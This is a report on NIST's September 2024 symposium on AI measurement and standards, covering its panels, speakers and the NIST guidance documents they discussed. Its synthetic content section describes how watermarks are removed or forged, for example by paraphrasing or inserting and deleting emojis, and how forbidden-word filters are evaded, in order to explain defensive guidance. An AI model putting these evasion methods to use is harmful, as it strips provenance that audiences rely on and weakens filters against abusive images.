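# The NIST symposium "Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust" (September 2024)

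## What the symposium was: organiser, programme and speakers

"Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust" was a public symposium on measurement and standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held it on 24 and 25 September 2024, at The George Washington University in Washington, DC, and online. Seven panels met over a day and a half, mostly on subjects for which NIST had just published guidance or was still writing it. These subjects included the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), the labelling of AI-made content, and international standards. President Biden had ordered much of this work eleven months earlier, in Executive Order 14110.

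### NIST, its framework and the order

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, founded by Congress in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It works on measurement, developing test methods, reference data and technical standards. It does not regulate, so its AI guidance is voluntary for companies. Elham Tabassi led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, testimony to Congress from 2023, Tabassi attributed the wide use of NIST's guidance to the agency's open process, which includes workshops, published drafts and comments from industry, universities, nonprofits and other agencies.

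That process produced the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023 and which gave two of the symposium's panels their titles. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 act. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) the work of handling AI risk falls into four functions:

- Govern concerns the organisation and not any single AI system. It covers who answers for decisions about risk, how much risk the organisation will accept, how it trains staff, and how it deals with data and software from outside suppliers. It runs through the other three functions.
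- Map means working out the context: what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and whom it could harm. At the end of it an organisation should know enough to decide whether to build or deploy the system at all.
- Measure means testing for the risks that mapping turned up, by numbers or by qualitative judgement, before deployment and regularly afterwards. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) belong here. Organisations should also write down the risks they cannot measure.
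- Manage means acting on the results. An organisation puts its resources into the most serious risks and decides whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also plans for incidents and keeps a way to switch the system off.

For example, a bank considering a model for screening loan applications would map which applicants the model could wrongly reject, measure how often it did so for different groups, and then manage the risk by changing the model, adding human review or dropping the purchase. NIST expects most users to start with mapping once their governance is in place, but cautions that the functions are not a checklist or a fixed sequence.

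The executive order set deadlines for this voluntary programme. It gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards" (Federal Register, 2023). NIST had to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI and another to its existing framework for secure software development. It also had to start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Separately, it had 180 days to work with suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar molecules on how to screen their orders.

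The order assigned the report on synthetic content (material that AI has generated or substantially altered) to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department passed the task to NIST. *AI Innovation Lab*, a June 2024 presentation by Tabassi (2024), lists the report's due date alongside those for a plan for global engagement on AI standards and guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what published data can reveal about any one person. Most of the tasks were due on 26 July 2024, two months before the symposium, but the privacy guidelines were due on 29 October and the final guidance on synthetic content on 24 December. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after the symposium, and a further order that month dealt with carrying out the revocation (Federal Register, 2025).

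### Which part of NIST held it

The NIST AI Innovation Lab (NAIIL), a unit of the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, organised the symposium. NIST's event page, *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust* (2024), gave the purpose of the meeting as discussing NAIIL's recent efforts. NAIIL was responsible for the AI RMF, research programmes for evaluating AI, and NIST's contribution to standards. It shared this work with another NIST body, and people sometimes mistakenly describe the symposium as a showcase for that body.

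The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was newer and had a narrower subject. Vice President Harris announced it in November 2023. A week before the symposium, NIST (2024) described its job as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, set out its plans alongside Tabassi in June 2024. AISI would build a government capability to test frontier models (the most capable of the day) directly, starting with abilities that could threaten national security, and would share its findings with the developers. In August it signed agreements with two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, these set the terms on which AISI would get access to major new models.

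NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, made the same distinction after the event. Her slides of 29 October 2024, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024), presented NAIIL and AISI as separate "pillars" of the agency's AI work, with the use of AI in NIST's own measurement science as another. She put the symposium under NAIIL, as an example of how it brings together public and private bodies, and the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements under AISI. *NIST Symposium to Explore Efforts to Advance Measurements and Standards* (2024), the advance notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, also presented the event as NAIIL's and mentioned AISI only as background.

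AISI's only visible participant in the programme was Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on leave, who moderated the panel on synthetic content. The agenda lists his affiliation only as "NIST", but NIST's *Unleashing AI Innovation, Enabling Trust Symposium Speaker Biographies* (2024) identifies him as a senior adviser to AISI. The choice makes sense, since Kelly's plans for AISI included guidance on detecting synthetic content.

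The two bodies were connected. Locascio credited them jointly with the five products that NIST had by then delivered under the order. The host of Washington AI Network's *Tammy Haddad Interview with Elham Tabassi* (2024) introduced Tabassi, who gave the June presentation on NAIIL, as AISI's chief technology officer. AISI's staff may therefore have been more involved in the symposium than the agenda shows. Slides by NIST (2026) show that a similar division of work, between the Information Technology Laboratory and AISI's successor, has outlasted the order.

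### The programme

The first day opened at 2 pm on 24 September and had two panels. The second day ran from 9:15 am to 5:45 pm, with five more panels and a half-hour keynote by Locascio after lunch. Every panel lasted an hour.

| Panel | Moderator | Panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI risk across the value chain (day 1) | Chloe Autio, NIST associate | Helen Toner, Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Taja Naidoo, Meta; Jessica Newman, UC Berkeley; Chris Meserole, Frontier Model Forum |
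| Synthetic content (day 1) | Rob Reich, NIST | Katherine Lee, Google DeepMind; Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn; Leonard Rosenthol, Adobe; William Corvey, DARPA |
| AI standards (day 2) | Jesse Dunietz, NIST | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI; Alex Givens, Center for Democracy and Technology; Rohit Israni, chair of the US standards committee INCITS/AI; Courtney Lang, Information Technology Industry Council |
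| Sociotechnical evaluations (day 2) | Jon Fiscus, NIST | Cathy O'Neil, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing; Brian Anderson, Coalition for Health AI; Doug Reynolds, MIT Lincoln Laboratory; Laura Weidinger, Google DeepMind |
| The AI RMF in government (day 2) | Martin Stanley, NIST | Matthew Johnson, Department of Defense; Mike Horton, Department of Transportation; Diane Staheli, National Security Council; Victoria Espinel, BSA |
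| The AI RMF abroad (day 2) | Alex Engler, White House | Eileen Donahoe, State Department; Roy Sugimura, AIST (Japan); Lee Wan Sie, Infocomm Media Development Authority (Singapore); Karine Perset, OECD; Evi Fuelle, Credo AI |
| AI's environmental impact (day 2) | Josh Saul, Bloomberg News | Sasha Luccioni, Hugging Face; Arti Garg, Hewlett Packard Enterprise; Eric Masanet, UC Santa Barbara; Udit Gupta, Cornell Tech |

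The AI value chain is the sequence of parties that supply data, train models, build applications on them, deploy them and use them. A sociotechnical evaluation tests an AI system together with the people who use it and the setting they use it in, rather than the model alone. The AI RMF had already touched on most of the programme's subjects. For example, its Govern function covers risks from third-party software and data. Its Measure function has a single line on the environmental impact of training a model, a subject the symposium gave an hour of its own.

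By kind of employer, the 29 listed panelists divide as follows:

- Nine came from companies: two from Google DeepMind and one each from Meta, Adobe, Hugging Face, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Credo AI, O'Neil's auditing firm and Israni's start-up, Certient AI.
- Two came from trade associations, the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA, which represents makers of business software.
- Five came from nonprofits: the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Partnership on AI, the Coalition for Health AI, the child-safety organisation Thorn, and the Frontier Model Forum.
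- Five came from universities and research centres.
- Five came from the US government, among them Corvey of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.
- Three came from foreign or international bodies: a Japanese research institute, a Singaporean government authority and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

A few people could be classified differently. The agenda listed Israni, a company founder, as chair of the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Staheli also worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by industry. If it is counted with the companies and trade associations, industry held twelve of the 29 places, making it the largest group but well short of a majority. Five of the seven moderators were listed under NIST, including Autio, a consultant whose other clients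 included private companies.

No panel was devoted to testing frontier models or to AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which were then about a month old, and none of the listed panelists worked for either company. There was also no dedicated session on red-teaming, secure software or synthetic DNA screening, which were all tasks under the executive order. Frontier testing probably had no panel because it was AISI's job within NIST, and the symposium was NAIIL's event. Any of these subjects could still have come up in a panel or in Locascio's keynote, since the session titles don't show everything that was discussed.

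### How far the agenda can be trusted

NIST's agenda may be wrong about at least one speaker. It listed Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, on the panel about government use of the AI RMF, and NIST printed her biography. BSA's *NIST Symposium* (2024), the association's notice for 25 September, lists the same moderator and the same three officials but names Shaundra Watson, a senior director of policy, instead of Espinel. BSA was in a better position to know whom it was sending, so a substitution looks likely. But the notice, like the agenda, was an announcement and not a report of what happened, and NIST still listed Espinel when it last updated the event page on 23 October, four weeks after the symposium. Both women worked for BSA, so a substitution would not change the tally of speakers by affiliation.

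Tabassi has a biography in the speakers' booklet but is not named on the agenda. The agenda lists no speaker for the opening and closing remarks on either day, and she may well have given some of them. The Washington AI Network (2024) pictured her addressing a reception in Washington on the evening of 24 September. The guests included the moderators Autio, Dunietz and Stanley and the panelists Toner, Lang, Israni and Masanet. Their presence there makes it more likely, but does not prove, that they also took part in the symposium.

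Recordings would settle such questions. According to a footnote in *Beyond the binary*, an account of the symposium by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, NIST posted recordings and transcripts on the event page with the agenda. The available copy of that page has the agenda and a link to the biographies, but no recordings or transcripts, and searches elsewhere have not found them. The text of Locascio's keynote is also missing. NIST publishes many of its leaders' speeches as "remarks as prepared", but no entry in its list is recognisable as the address of 25 September. Her October slides may overlap with the speech, but she made them a month later for a different audience, so they cannot replace it.

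## The NIST documents the panels discussed

Three of the seven panels were based on documents that NIST had written under the executive order. In October 2024 Locascio counted five products as delivered: a guide to the risks of generative AI, a plan for international work on AI standards, guidance on secure software development, software for testing models under attack, and guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, though the misuse guidelines were only a draft. A sixth document, on synthetic content, had its own panel but was not yet final.

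NIST released four of the documents for comment together in spring 2024, with a deadline of 2 June (Federal Register, 2024). It published the final versions of three of them on 26 July and of the synthetic content report on 20 November, according to its page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. All the documents were voluntary.

| Document | Subject | Status at the symposium | Panel |
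|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Final | Generative AI risk across the value chain |
| AI 100-4 | Synthetic content | Draft | Synthetic content |
| AI 100-5 | International AI standards | Final | AI standards |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI | Final | None |
| Dioptra | Software for testing models under attack | Released | None |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of dual-use foundation models | Draft | None |

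### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the general AI RMF to one sector or technology. The framework divides its four functions into numbered outcomes that an organisation should reach, and AI 600-1 suggests actions for these outcomes that are specific to generative AI. Each action is labelled with the risks it addresses. Each group of actions ends with a list of the kinds of people who would carry them out, whom NIST calls "AI actors".

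The profile has eight authors, three of whom (Chloe Autio, Jesse Dunietz and Martin Stanley) moderated panels at the symposium. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, list twelve risks:

- easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false
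- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias, and outputs that become too uniform
- poor arrangements between people and AI, such as relying on a system too much
- damage to information integrity, for example through disinformation
- weaker information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
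- problems with components from other parties in the value chain

The entry on abusive content shows how the profile works. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, NIST is concerned that generative tools make it easier to produce and find sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults, particularly realistic "deepfakes" of real people. Under Govern, the profile suggests that organisations adopt policies and mechanisms to keep their systems from generating such images. Those in charge of governance, development and deployment are responsible for this. Under Measure, testers check whether the training data contains obscene material. Under Manage, those who deploy and run the system filter user requests and the model's output.

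A company that builds an app on someone else's model can write policies and install filters, but it usually can't inspect the training data. It depends on its supplier for that, so the profile treats the value chain as a separate risk.

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) explains how the filters work, which the profile does not. It describes classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that screen training images, prompts or outputs, and simpler lists of forbidden words. Removing every abusive image from the training data may not be enough, because a model trained on innocent pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults can combine the two. Word lists are easy to get round, for example by putting extra characters between words.

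The final version of the profile has just over 200 suggested actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's figure of over 400 was NIST's count for the April draft. Even 200 is a lot for a small organisation, and NIST expects users to choose the actions that suit their situation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objected to the draft on more basic grounds. It wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF (EPIC, 2024). NIST kept a separate list of generative AI risks, but it tied every action in the profile to an outcome in the AI RMF.

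### Watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

The synthetic content report covers two approaches. Provenance tracking records where content came from, either in a watermark or in metadata (descriptive information attached to a file). Detection looks for signs that AI made or altered the content, whether or not anyone recorded its origin.

A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be overt, like a logo across a photograph, or covert, so that people don't notice it and only a program can find it. One covert method for text influences which words a language model chooses. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software uses the preceding words to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. A detector that uses the same rule can rebuild the lists and count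 the green tokens.

For example, suppose each list holds half the vocabulary. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should then contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is almost six standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to be chance. In a text of only 20 tokens, the same share would be 14 green tokens instead of the expected 10, a difference of less than two standard deviations that could plausibly be chance.

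This method works only when the wording can vary, so it can't watermark the answer to "1 + 1 =". But when the wording can vary, an attacker can also ask a second model to paraphrase the text. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20% for passages of about 225 words, though a related study found only a slight loss of accuracy for passages longer than about 400 words. An attacker can also have the model insert an emoji throughout its answer and then delete them all. This changes the preceding words, so the detector rebuilds the wrong lists.

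Image watermarks can change individual pixels, the balance of fine and coarse detail, or the random noise from which many image generators start. Researchers have proved that adding noise to an image and then cleaning it up reliably removes any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. Patterns in the starting noise are harder to remove, but researchers have done so with enough access to the detector or enough watermarked images.

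Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one study, detectors attributed the attackers' text to another model 80% of the time. Publishing the detector would let everyone check content, but it would also let attackers test their forgeries. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can usually switch watermarking off by editing the code.

Metadata can hold much more, such as the time of creation, the tool and the editing history. Unsigned metadata is easy to change, so a stronger version adds a digital signature. The camera, editing program or author signs the content and its metadata with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that neither has changed. A certificate authority, a trusted third party, confirms whose key it is. The best-known specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, and covers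 images, audio and video.

Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploaded files, partly to protect users' privacy, and this is the most common failure. A valid signature shows only that someone vouched for the metadata, which may still be wrong. A camera might sign a photograph that its own AI has already altered. Thieves may extract the secret key from a camera, and attackers occasionally break into certificate authorities. Freelance photographers and eyewitnesses, on whom news organisations rely, may not have the tools or certificates to sign anything.

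Detectors need no cooperation from whoever made the content. They look for signs such as shadows that don't match the light, unnatural blinking, statistical patterns in the pixels or unusually predictable wording. They work best on the generators they were trained on, but users often don't know which generator might have made the content. On images from unfamiliar generators, detectors were 61% to 70% accurate in one study and 50% to 62% in another. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of real and synthetic images. In one survey, accuracy on video ranged from 62% to 99%, depending on the method and test data.

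Several studies found text detectors little better than chance on short passages. Detectors also flag English by non-native writers as AI-generated more often than English by native writers. False alarms can do serious harm, and NIST mentions students wrongly accused of cheating. Some researchers therefore prefer to set a very low false-alarm rate first and then measure how much synthetic content a detector still catches. Unaided human judgement is also unreliable, since two of the three studies NIST cites on it found it close to chance. Along with the April drafts, NIST (2024) launched a series of challenges to improve methods for distinguishing human from AI content.

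NIST relies on no single technique because each fails in different ways. A robust watermark can survive an upload that strips out metadata, but signed metadata holds more detail and is harder to forge, so NIST suggests attaching both to an image. Neither helps much against a determined person with an open model, and detectors remain useful in that case despite their errors. Even accurate provenance information may not affect people as intended, and in one experiment, viewers who saw incomplete or falsified provenance information trusted honest media less than if they had seen none.

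### What changed between the draft and the final report

The version available at the symposium was the April draft of *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*. In it, NIST already said that no technique was a complete solution, but was more optimistic about several of them than in the final version. The draft described cryptographically applied watermarks as comparatively difficult to attack. In the final version, NIST wrote that researchers had consistently found most current schemes vulnerable to removal, and added the mathematical results. The draft called image detection performance "high" at an accuracy of 52% to 76%, while the final version refers to "substantial error rates". NIST also added a warning that most of the approaches may be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

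Neither version names authors, but both thank the same ten NIST staff and guest researchers, beginning with Bilva Chandra. Jesse Dunietz is listed last in the draft and second in the final version, which may mean he did much of the revision.

NIST lists 48 submissions on the draft. Six came from organisations that later had someone on the symposium's programme: Adobe, Thorn, BSA, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), the Partnership on AI, and the INCITS committee on AI. Two of these six comments can be compared with the final text.

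The Partnership on AI (2024) asked NIST to treat signed metadata separately and more fully. The final report does so, with new material on certificates, stolen keys and untrusted signers. The group also asked NIST to distinguish consistently between direct disclosure, which an audience sees, and indirect disclosure, which only machines read. The draft had opened its technical chapter with this distinction, but the final report mostly confines it to a new section on labels. That section does address the group's underlying concern about how audiences understand what they see.

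CDT's *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) dealt at length with abusive images. It asked NIST to discuss existing databases of hashes (digital fingerprints that let platforms recognise a known image without sharing it), such as StopNCII, and suggested warning messages for users whose prompts trigger a filter. Both appear in the final report. But CDT objected to using classifiers to remove sexual material from training data to prevent non-consensual images of adults. Consent is not visible in a picture, so such a filter would also remove lawful material. NIST acknowledged this problem but still suggested using the classifiers.

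None of this proves that a particular comment caused a particular change, since other submissions may have made the same points or NIST's staff may have thought of them independently. The revision also introduced at least one mistake. The draft said that sharing hashes "may not prevent" the harms of abusive images but could reduce them. The same sentence in the final version says that it "will prevent all harms", evidently because someone left out "not".

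### The plan for AI standards

AI 100-5, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, concerns consensus standards. Companies, governments and others negotiate these in a recognised body, such as the joint committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, so NIST does not write them alone. Dunietz, who moderated the panel on standards, and Tabassi both helped write the plan.

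The plan sorts possible subjects into three tiers according to how much is known about them:

- Ready for standardization, and urgent: shared terminology, methods of testing AI systems, risk management, security and privacy, and ways of showing where digital content came from.
- Needing more scientific work first: for example, the energy that AI models use.
- Needing foundational work: for example, explainability, meaning methods that show why a system produced a given output.

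Energy use and explainability pose different measurement problems. Energy is a well-understood physical quantity, and a data centre can meter its electricity, but it is difficult to decide what to count. A figure for one model might cover only its training or also its later use, and it might or might not include cooling, idle machines and failed training runs. Two companies could therefore measure correctly and still publish numbers that can't be compared. More research and some agreement on what to count could fix this, so the middle tier makes sense for energy use.

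It isn't yet clear what a correct measurement of explainability would be. For example, a method may highlight the words in a loan application that supposedly led a model to reject it, and this explanation may sound convincing without matching what the model computed. There is usually no independent record of the model's reasons to check the explanation against. A standard written now could therefore give official backing to wrong explanations.

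The first tier also calls for some caution. In July, NIST ranked the origins of digital content as ready for standardization, and four months later it reported that attackers could remove most watermarks. The two positions are compatible if the standard covers only how to record and sign provenance information. C2PA was already taking its specification to an ISO committee. A standard that guarantees watermarks survive attack would be premature. NIST issued a revised edition of the plan in 2025.

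### Secure development, Dioptra and the misuse guidelines

SP 800-218A extends NIST's existing framework for secure software development to generative AI. Harold Booth, Murugiah Souppaya, Martin Stanley and colleagues wrote it. Locascio summed it up as reducing threats to training data. An attacker who slips altered examples into that data can make a model behave badly, so developers should check where their data comes from and look for tampering. The guidance also covers protecting a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and the main thing a thief would want. It addresses companies that buy AI systems as well as those that make them.

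Dioptra is an open-source program. NIST researchers developed it and released an earlier version in 2022. A user chooses a model, an attack and, if desired, a defence, and Dioptra measures how the model's performance changes. For example, a team could measure how far an image classifier's accuracy falls when someone makes tiny changes to the pictures, and how much of that loss a defence recovers. The results apply only to the attacks the team has tried.

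AI 800-1 came from AISI, not NAIIL. It covers dual-use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that could also help someone do serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The draft recommends that developers estimate such risks before building a model, protect it from theft, test it, and delay deployment until they have the risks under control. After release, they should watch for misuse and publish information about how they handle it. The public comment period closed on 9 September, two weeks before the symposium, and AISI published a second draft in January 2025.

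## What attendees reported and what panelists had published

Accounts from two sources give some idea of what people said at the symposium. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland summarised the whole event, and Ken Huang, a technology executive who works with the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, wrote two articles about the first day.

Eversheds Sutherland's summary covers more but names no speakers, and it attributes most points to "panelists" or "experts." The firm doesn't say whether its lawyers attended or worked from the recordings. It wrote for companies that want to know what the law may soon require, which probably affected which points it included.

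Law360's *Risk Management Takeaways From NIST's AI Symposium*, an article for lawyers, may not be a separate account from the Eversheds summary. Its opening sentence refers to "responsible innovation throughout the AI ecosystem", a phrase that also appears in the summary's first paragraph, and the same lawyers may have written both.

### Responsibility along the value chain

The main theme of the Eversheds summary is that any company along the value chain can introduce risk, not only the developer of an AI system and the organisation that deploys it. For example, a hospital might buy a medical-note summariser that a start-up built on a larger company's model. A wrong summary could result from the training data, the model, the start-up's instructions to the model, or a doctor who didn't check the output.

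According to Eversheds Sutherland, panelists thought that development usually follows a predictable sequence despite this complexity, so companies can often decide in advance who will handle which risk. They recommended NIST's AI RMF Playbook for adapting the framework to a company's own processes. The firm called detailed contracts a crucial first step because they can specify who oversees, tests and corrects a system. But it expected that contracts alone would not be enough to manage the many interactions between users, software suppliers and infrastructure companies. For example, the hospital has a contract with the start-up but may have none with the company that trained the model.

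Huang's second article covered the same panel. In a short notice in *Reflections on NIST Symposium in September 2024, Part 2*, Rempe (2024) summarises the article as describing a model of shared responsibility with three layers: providers, applications and users. In the hospital example, these would be the AI model's maker, the start-up, and the hospital with its doctors. Rempe credits the three-layer model to experts at the symposium, but Huang may have arranged their remarks into layers himself, as his first article also proposed his own framework.

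The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the responsibilities more finely, by role. It separates application developers from the companies that provide platforms for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). An agent platform doesn't fit neatly into the three-layer model because it sits between the model's provider and the application.

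### Meta's test of the guidance

Panelist Taja Naidoo of Meta led work on its Open Loop programme, which had companies try out NIST's guidance. Neither account reports what she said on the panel, so the programme's results are only background to the discussion.

Meta's Open Loop uses policy prototyping, in which companies apply a proposed or existing policy to their own work and report what is unclear or impractical. Its *Generative AI Risk Management* describes a US programme that began in November 2023 in partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Participants included start-ups, multinationals and companies that specialise in AI risk and assurance. They attended workshops and gave feedback on the AI RMF. The first phase, from January to April 2024, involved 40 companies and dealt with red-teaming and synthetic content.

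Outside experts also contributed. *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program* (Ithier, 2024) announced on 21 June that the first report was available, so NIST could have used it before finishing the generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July.

A second report came in November 2024 from companies that had studied the draft profile and begun applying it. They wanted NIST to define the value chain more clearly, including its actors and their roles and responsibilities. They also wanted international standards to leave companies free to make decisions based on how they use generative AI. The request for defined roles supports the concern that Eversheds reported. The request for flexibility is harder to assess because it could spare companies irrelevant work, but it would also give them more say over their own obligations and make their practices harder to compare.

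The number of companies that examined the profile is uncertain. Naidoo's entry in NIST's *Speaker Biographies* (2024) says a group of 40 explored both the AI RMF and AI 600-1. But Meta gives that figure only for the first phase, which was ending when NIST published the draft profile in April, and gives no number for the second report.

Meta also had a stake in the results, because it develops generative AI models that the guidance covers. The exercise can show which instructions companies found confusing, but not whether following them reduced harm. Some of the criticism may have been out of date when it appeared, because NIST had published the final profile four months earlier, with about half as many suggested actions as the draft.

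### Huang's article on synthetic content

*Reflections on NIST Symposium in September 2024, Part 1* (Huang, 2024) is weak evidence of what the synthetic content panel said, because almost all of it is about an idea the discussion gave Huang for classifying synthetic data. His "3D matrix" classifies data by who uses it, who generates it and its properties, such as how closely it resembles real data or how well it protects privacy.

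Most of Huang's examples are artificial data for training or testing systems, whereas NIST's draft report was mainly about AI-made content that reaches the public. The two raise different problems. A bank that invents customer records to test a fraud detector needs them to resemble real records without exposing real customers. Viewers of a fake video of a politician may not know it is fake, and the problem gets worse as the video becomes more realistic. Huang's proposals include scoring the realism of datasets and requiring a reason for generating large volumes of data. He also recommends labelling standards, which are closer to NIST's subject, but he doesn't attribute that recommendation to a panelist.

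After the panel, Huang discussed the matrix with Rob Reich, Leonard Rosenthol and William Corvey. He writes that they found it intriguing and that Reich encouraged him to write about it. His account confirms that the three men were there, which the agenda alone could not, but it isn't evidence that they agreed with the matrix or had said anything similar on stage.

### Standards and regulation

Eversheds Sutherland expected standards to arrive in stages, beginning with definitions and methods for testing AI. The reasoning follows NIST's plan for international standards, AI 100-5, which puts subjects with a sound scientific basis first. Speakers from both industry and civil society supported this order. They also wanted a wider range of people to help write standards, so that the standards would be more credible and last longer.

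Some of the subjects the firm listed as ready for standards would help with the value chain problem, including what companies tell each other about their systems and data, practices for training data, and plans for responding to incidents. With a common format for such information, the hospital's supplier could pass on what it knew about the underlying model. The experts agreed with NIST that a standard for explainability would have to wait.

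According to the account of the panel on using the AI RMF abroad, an OECD representative described a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. Officials from Japan and Singapore discussed "crosswalks", documents that match the provisions of their national frameworks to those of the AI RMF. A company that already follows Singapore's framework can use a crosswalk to see which parts of the AI RMF it has covered. A US diplomat mentioned the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, due in San Francisco that November. Going by the agenda, these speakers were probably Karine Perset, Roy Sugimura, Lee Wan Sie and Eileen Donahoe.

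The firm's remaining theme was that AI fits neither of the usual models of regulation, "vertical" rules that cover one sector, such as insurance, and "horizontal" rules that apply across sectors. Panelists considered whether AI combined too many technologies and served too many industries for either model to work. US rules were already fragmented, with some covering particular industries, others particular outputs such as deepfakes, and others a single stage such as training. Without a comprehensive federal law, companies also had to follow differing state laws.

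Eversheds's conclusion that AI "defies" the traditional models goes further than its own report of the discussion supports, since it wrote that panelists had only "grappled with the idea" that it might. The argument also leaves out a common compromise, in which a general law sets minimum duties and each sector's regulator adds its own. No panel focused mainly on regulation, so the theme may reflect the firm's interests more than the balance of the discussion.

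### Testing AI together with its users

The main point Eversheds reported about sociotechnical evaluation was that speakers urged organisations to study how their AI systems affect people in practice. Experts didn't agree on how to measure safety, accuracy or effectiveness, so a company that tested only a model's capability could overlook both social harm and legal risk.

One of the panelists, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, had already published a detailed scheme for such testing. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide evaluation into three layers, which they illustrate with misinformation:

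- Capability: how often does the system produce false statements?
- Human interaction: do people believe them, given who is using the system, for what purpose, and with what labels or warnings?
- Systemic impact: do the false statements damage public knowledge or trust in the media, and are there institutions that can correct them?

Capability test results can be misleading on their own. Suppose one system gives 40 false answers in every 1,000 and another gives 20. If the first shows its sources clearly, perhaps only one user in ten believes a false answer, so users believe 4 false answers. If the second shows no sources and half its users believe its false answers, users believe 10, even though the second system scored better on the test.

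The scheme is based on ideas from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed each component of a system separately and added up the results, which worked for tightly controlled industrial processes. That approach works less well when people and software can interact in many ways, because harm may come from the interaction even if no component fails. Weidinger and colleagues don't require the layers to follow a fixed order, and some methods belong to more than one layer. For example, a tester who tries to misuse a system learns both what it can do and how much effort misuse takes.

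The researchers also collected existing safety evaluations in a public repository and found three main gaps, one of which concerned systems that handle images, audio or video. To fill this gap, they suggested adapting existing tests to these media, transcribing the output so that text-based tests could assess it, and using AI models to help evaluate the systems.

Their scheme shows an evaluator where to look, but does not define what result would be safe enough. They acknowledge that this judgement depends on values as well as measurement. Effects on a whole society are also difficult to test for before many people use a system. The paper offers a framework and a survey, but does not test whether evaluating all three layers predicts harm better than capability tests do. Later researchers have used the scheme without changing its structure. For example, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*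 (2025), a paper about disagreements among the people who label data for language models, sets out the same three layers.

### Measuring energy use

The dominant view at the symposium, according to Eversheds Sutherland, was that the available data were too unclear and incomplete to support reliable conclusions about AI's climate risks. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, an open-source AI company, was on the environmental panel and had been measuring AI's climate effects. Her work is consistent with that view, since researchers can measure particular models without knowing what the whole industry uses.

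Many studies had looked only at the energy needed to train a model. Kneese (2024), in *Measuring AI's Environmental Impacts Requires Empirical Research and Standards*, credits researchers at Hugging Face with also measuring the energy and carbon emissions of models in use. To calculate emissions, researchers need to know where a model runs as well as how much electricity it uses. A chip that draws 500 watts for two hours uses one kilowatt-hour, which causes 400 grams of carbon dioxide emissions if the local grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 50 grams if the grid emits 50.

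Luccioni (2024) reported two main energy comparisons in *AI & Sustainability*, slides for a standards workshop that June. Generating content took more energy than "discriminative" tasks, such as sorting spam from other emails, and training took orders of magnitude more energy than inference (running a finished model).

Everyday use can still matter despite the training result. If training a model takes one million kilowatt-hours and answering a query takes 0.001, a billion queries use as much energy as training. At ten million queries a day, that takes 100 days. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a comparison of training and use needs to state the number of queries.

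Electricity for running models is only part of AI's environmental impact. Kneese points to the mining of minerals, the manufacture and disposal of chips, and the water that data centres use. She cites a forecast that AI and cryptocurrencies would together double data centres' energy consumption by 2026, but this combined figure doesn't show how much is due to AI. When a commercial model runs only on its company's servers, outsiders usually depend on the company for data.

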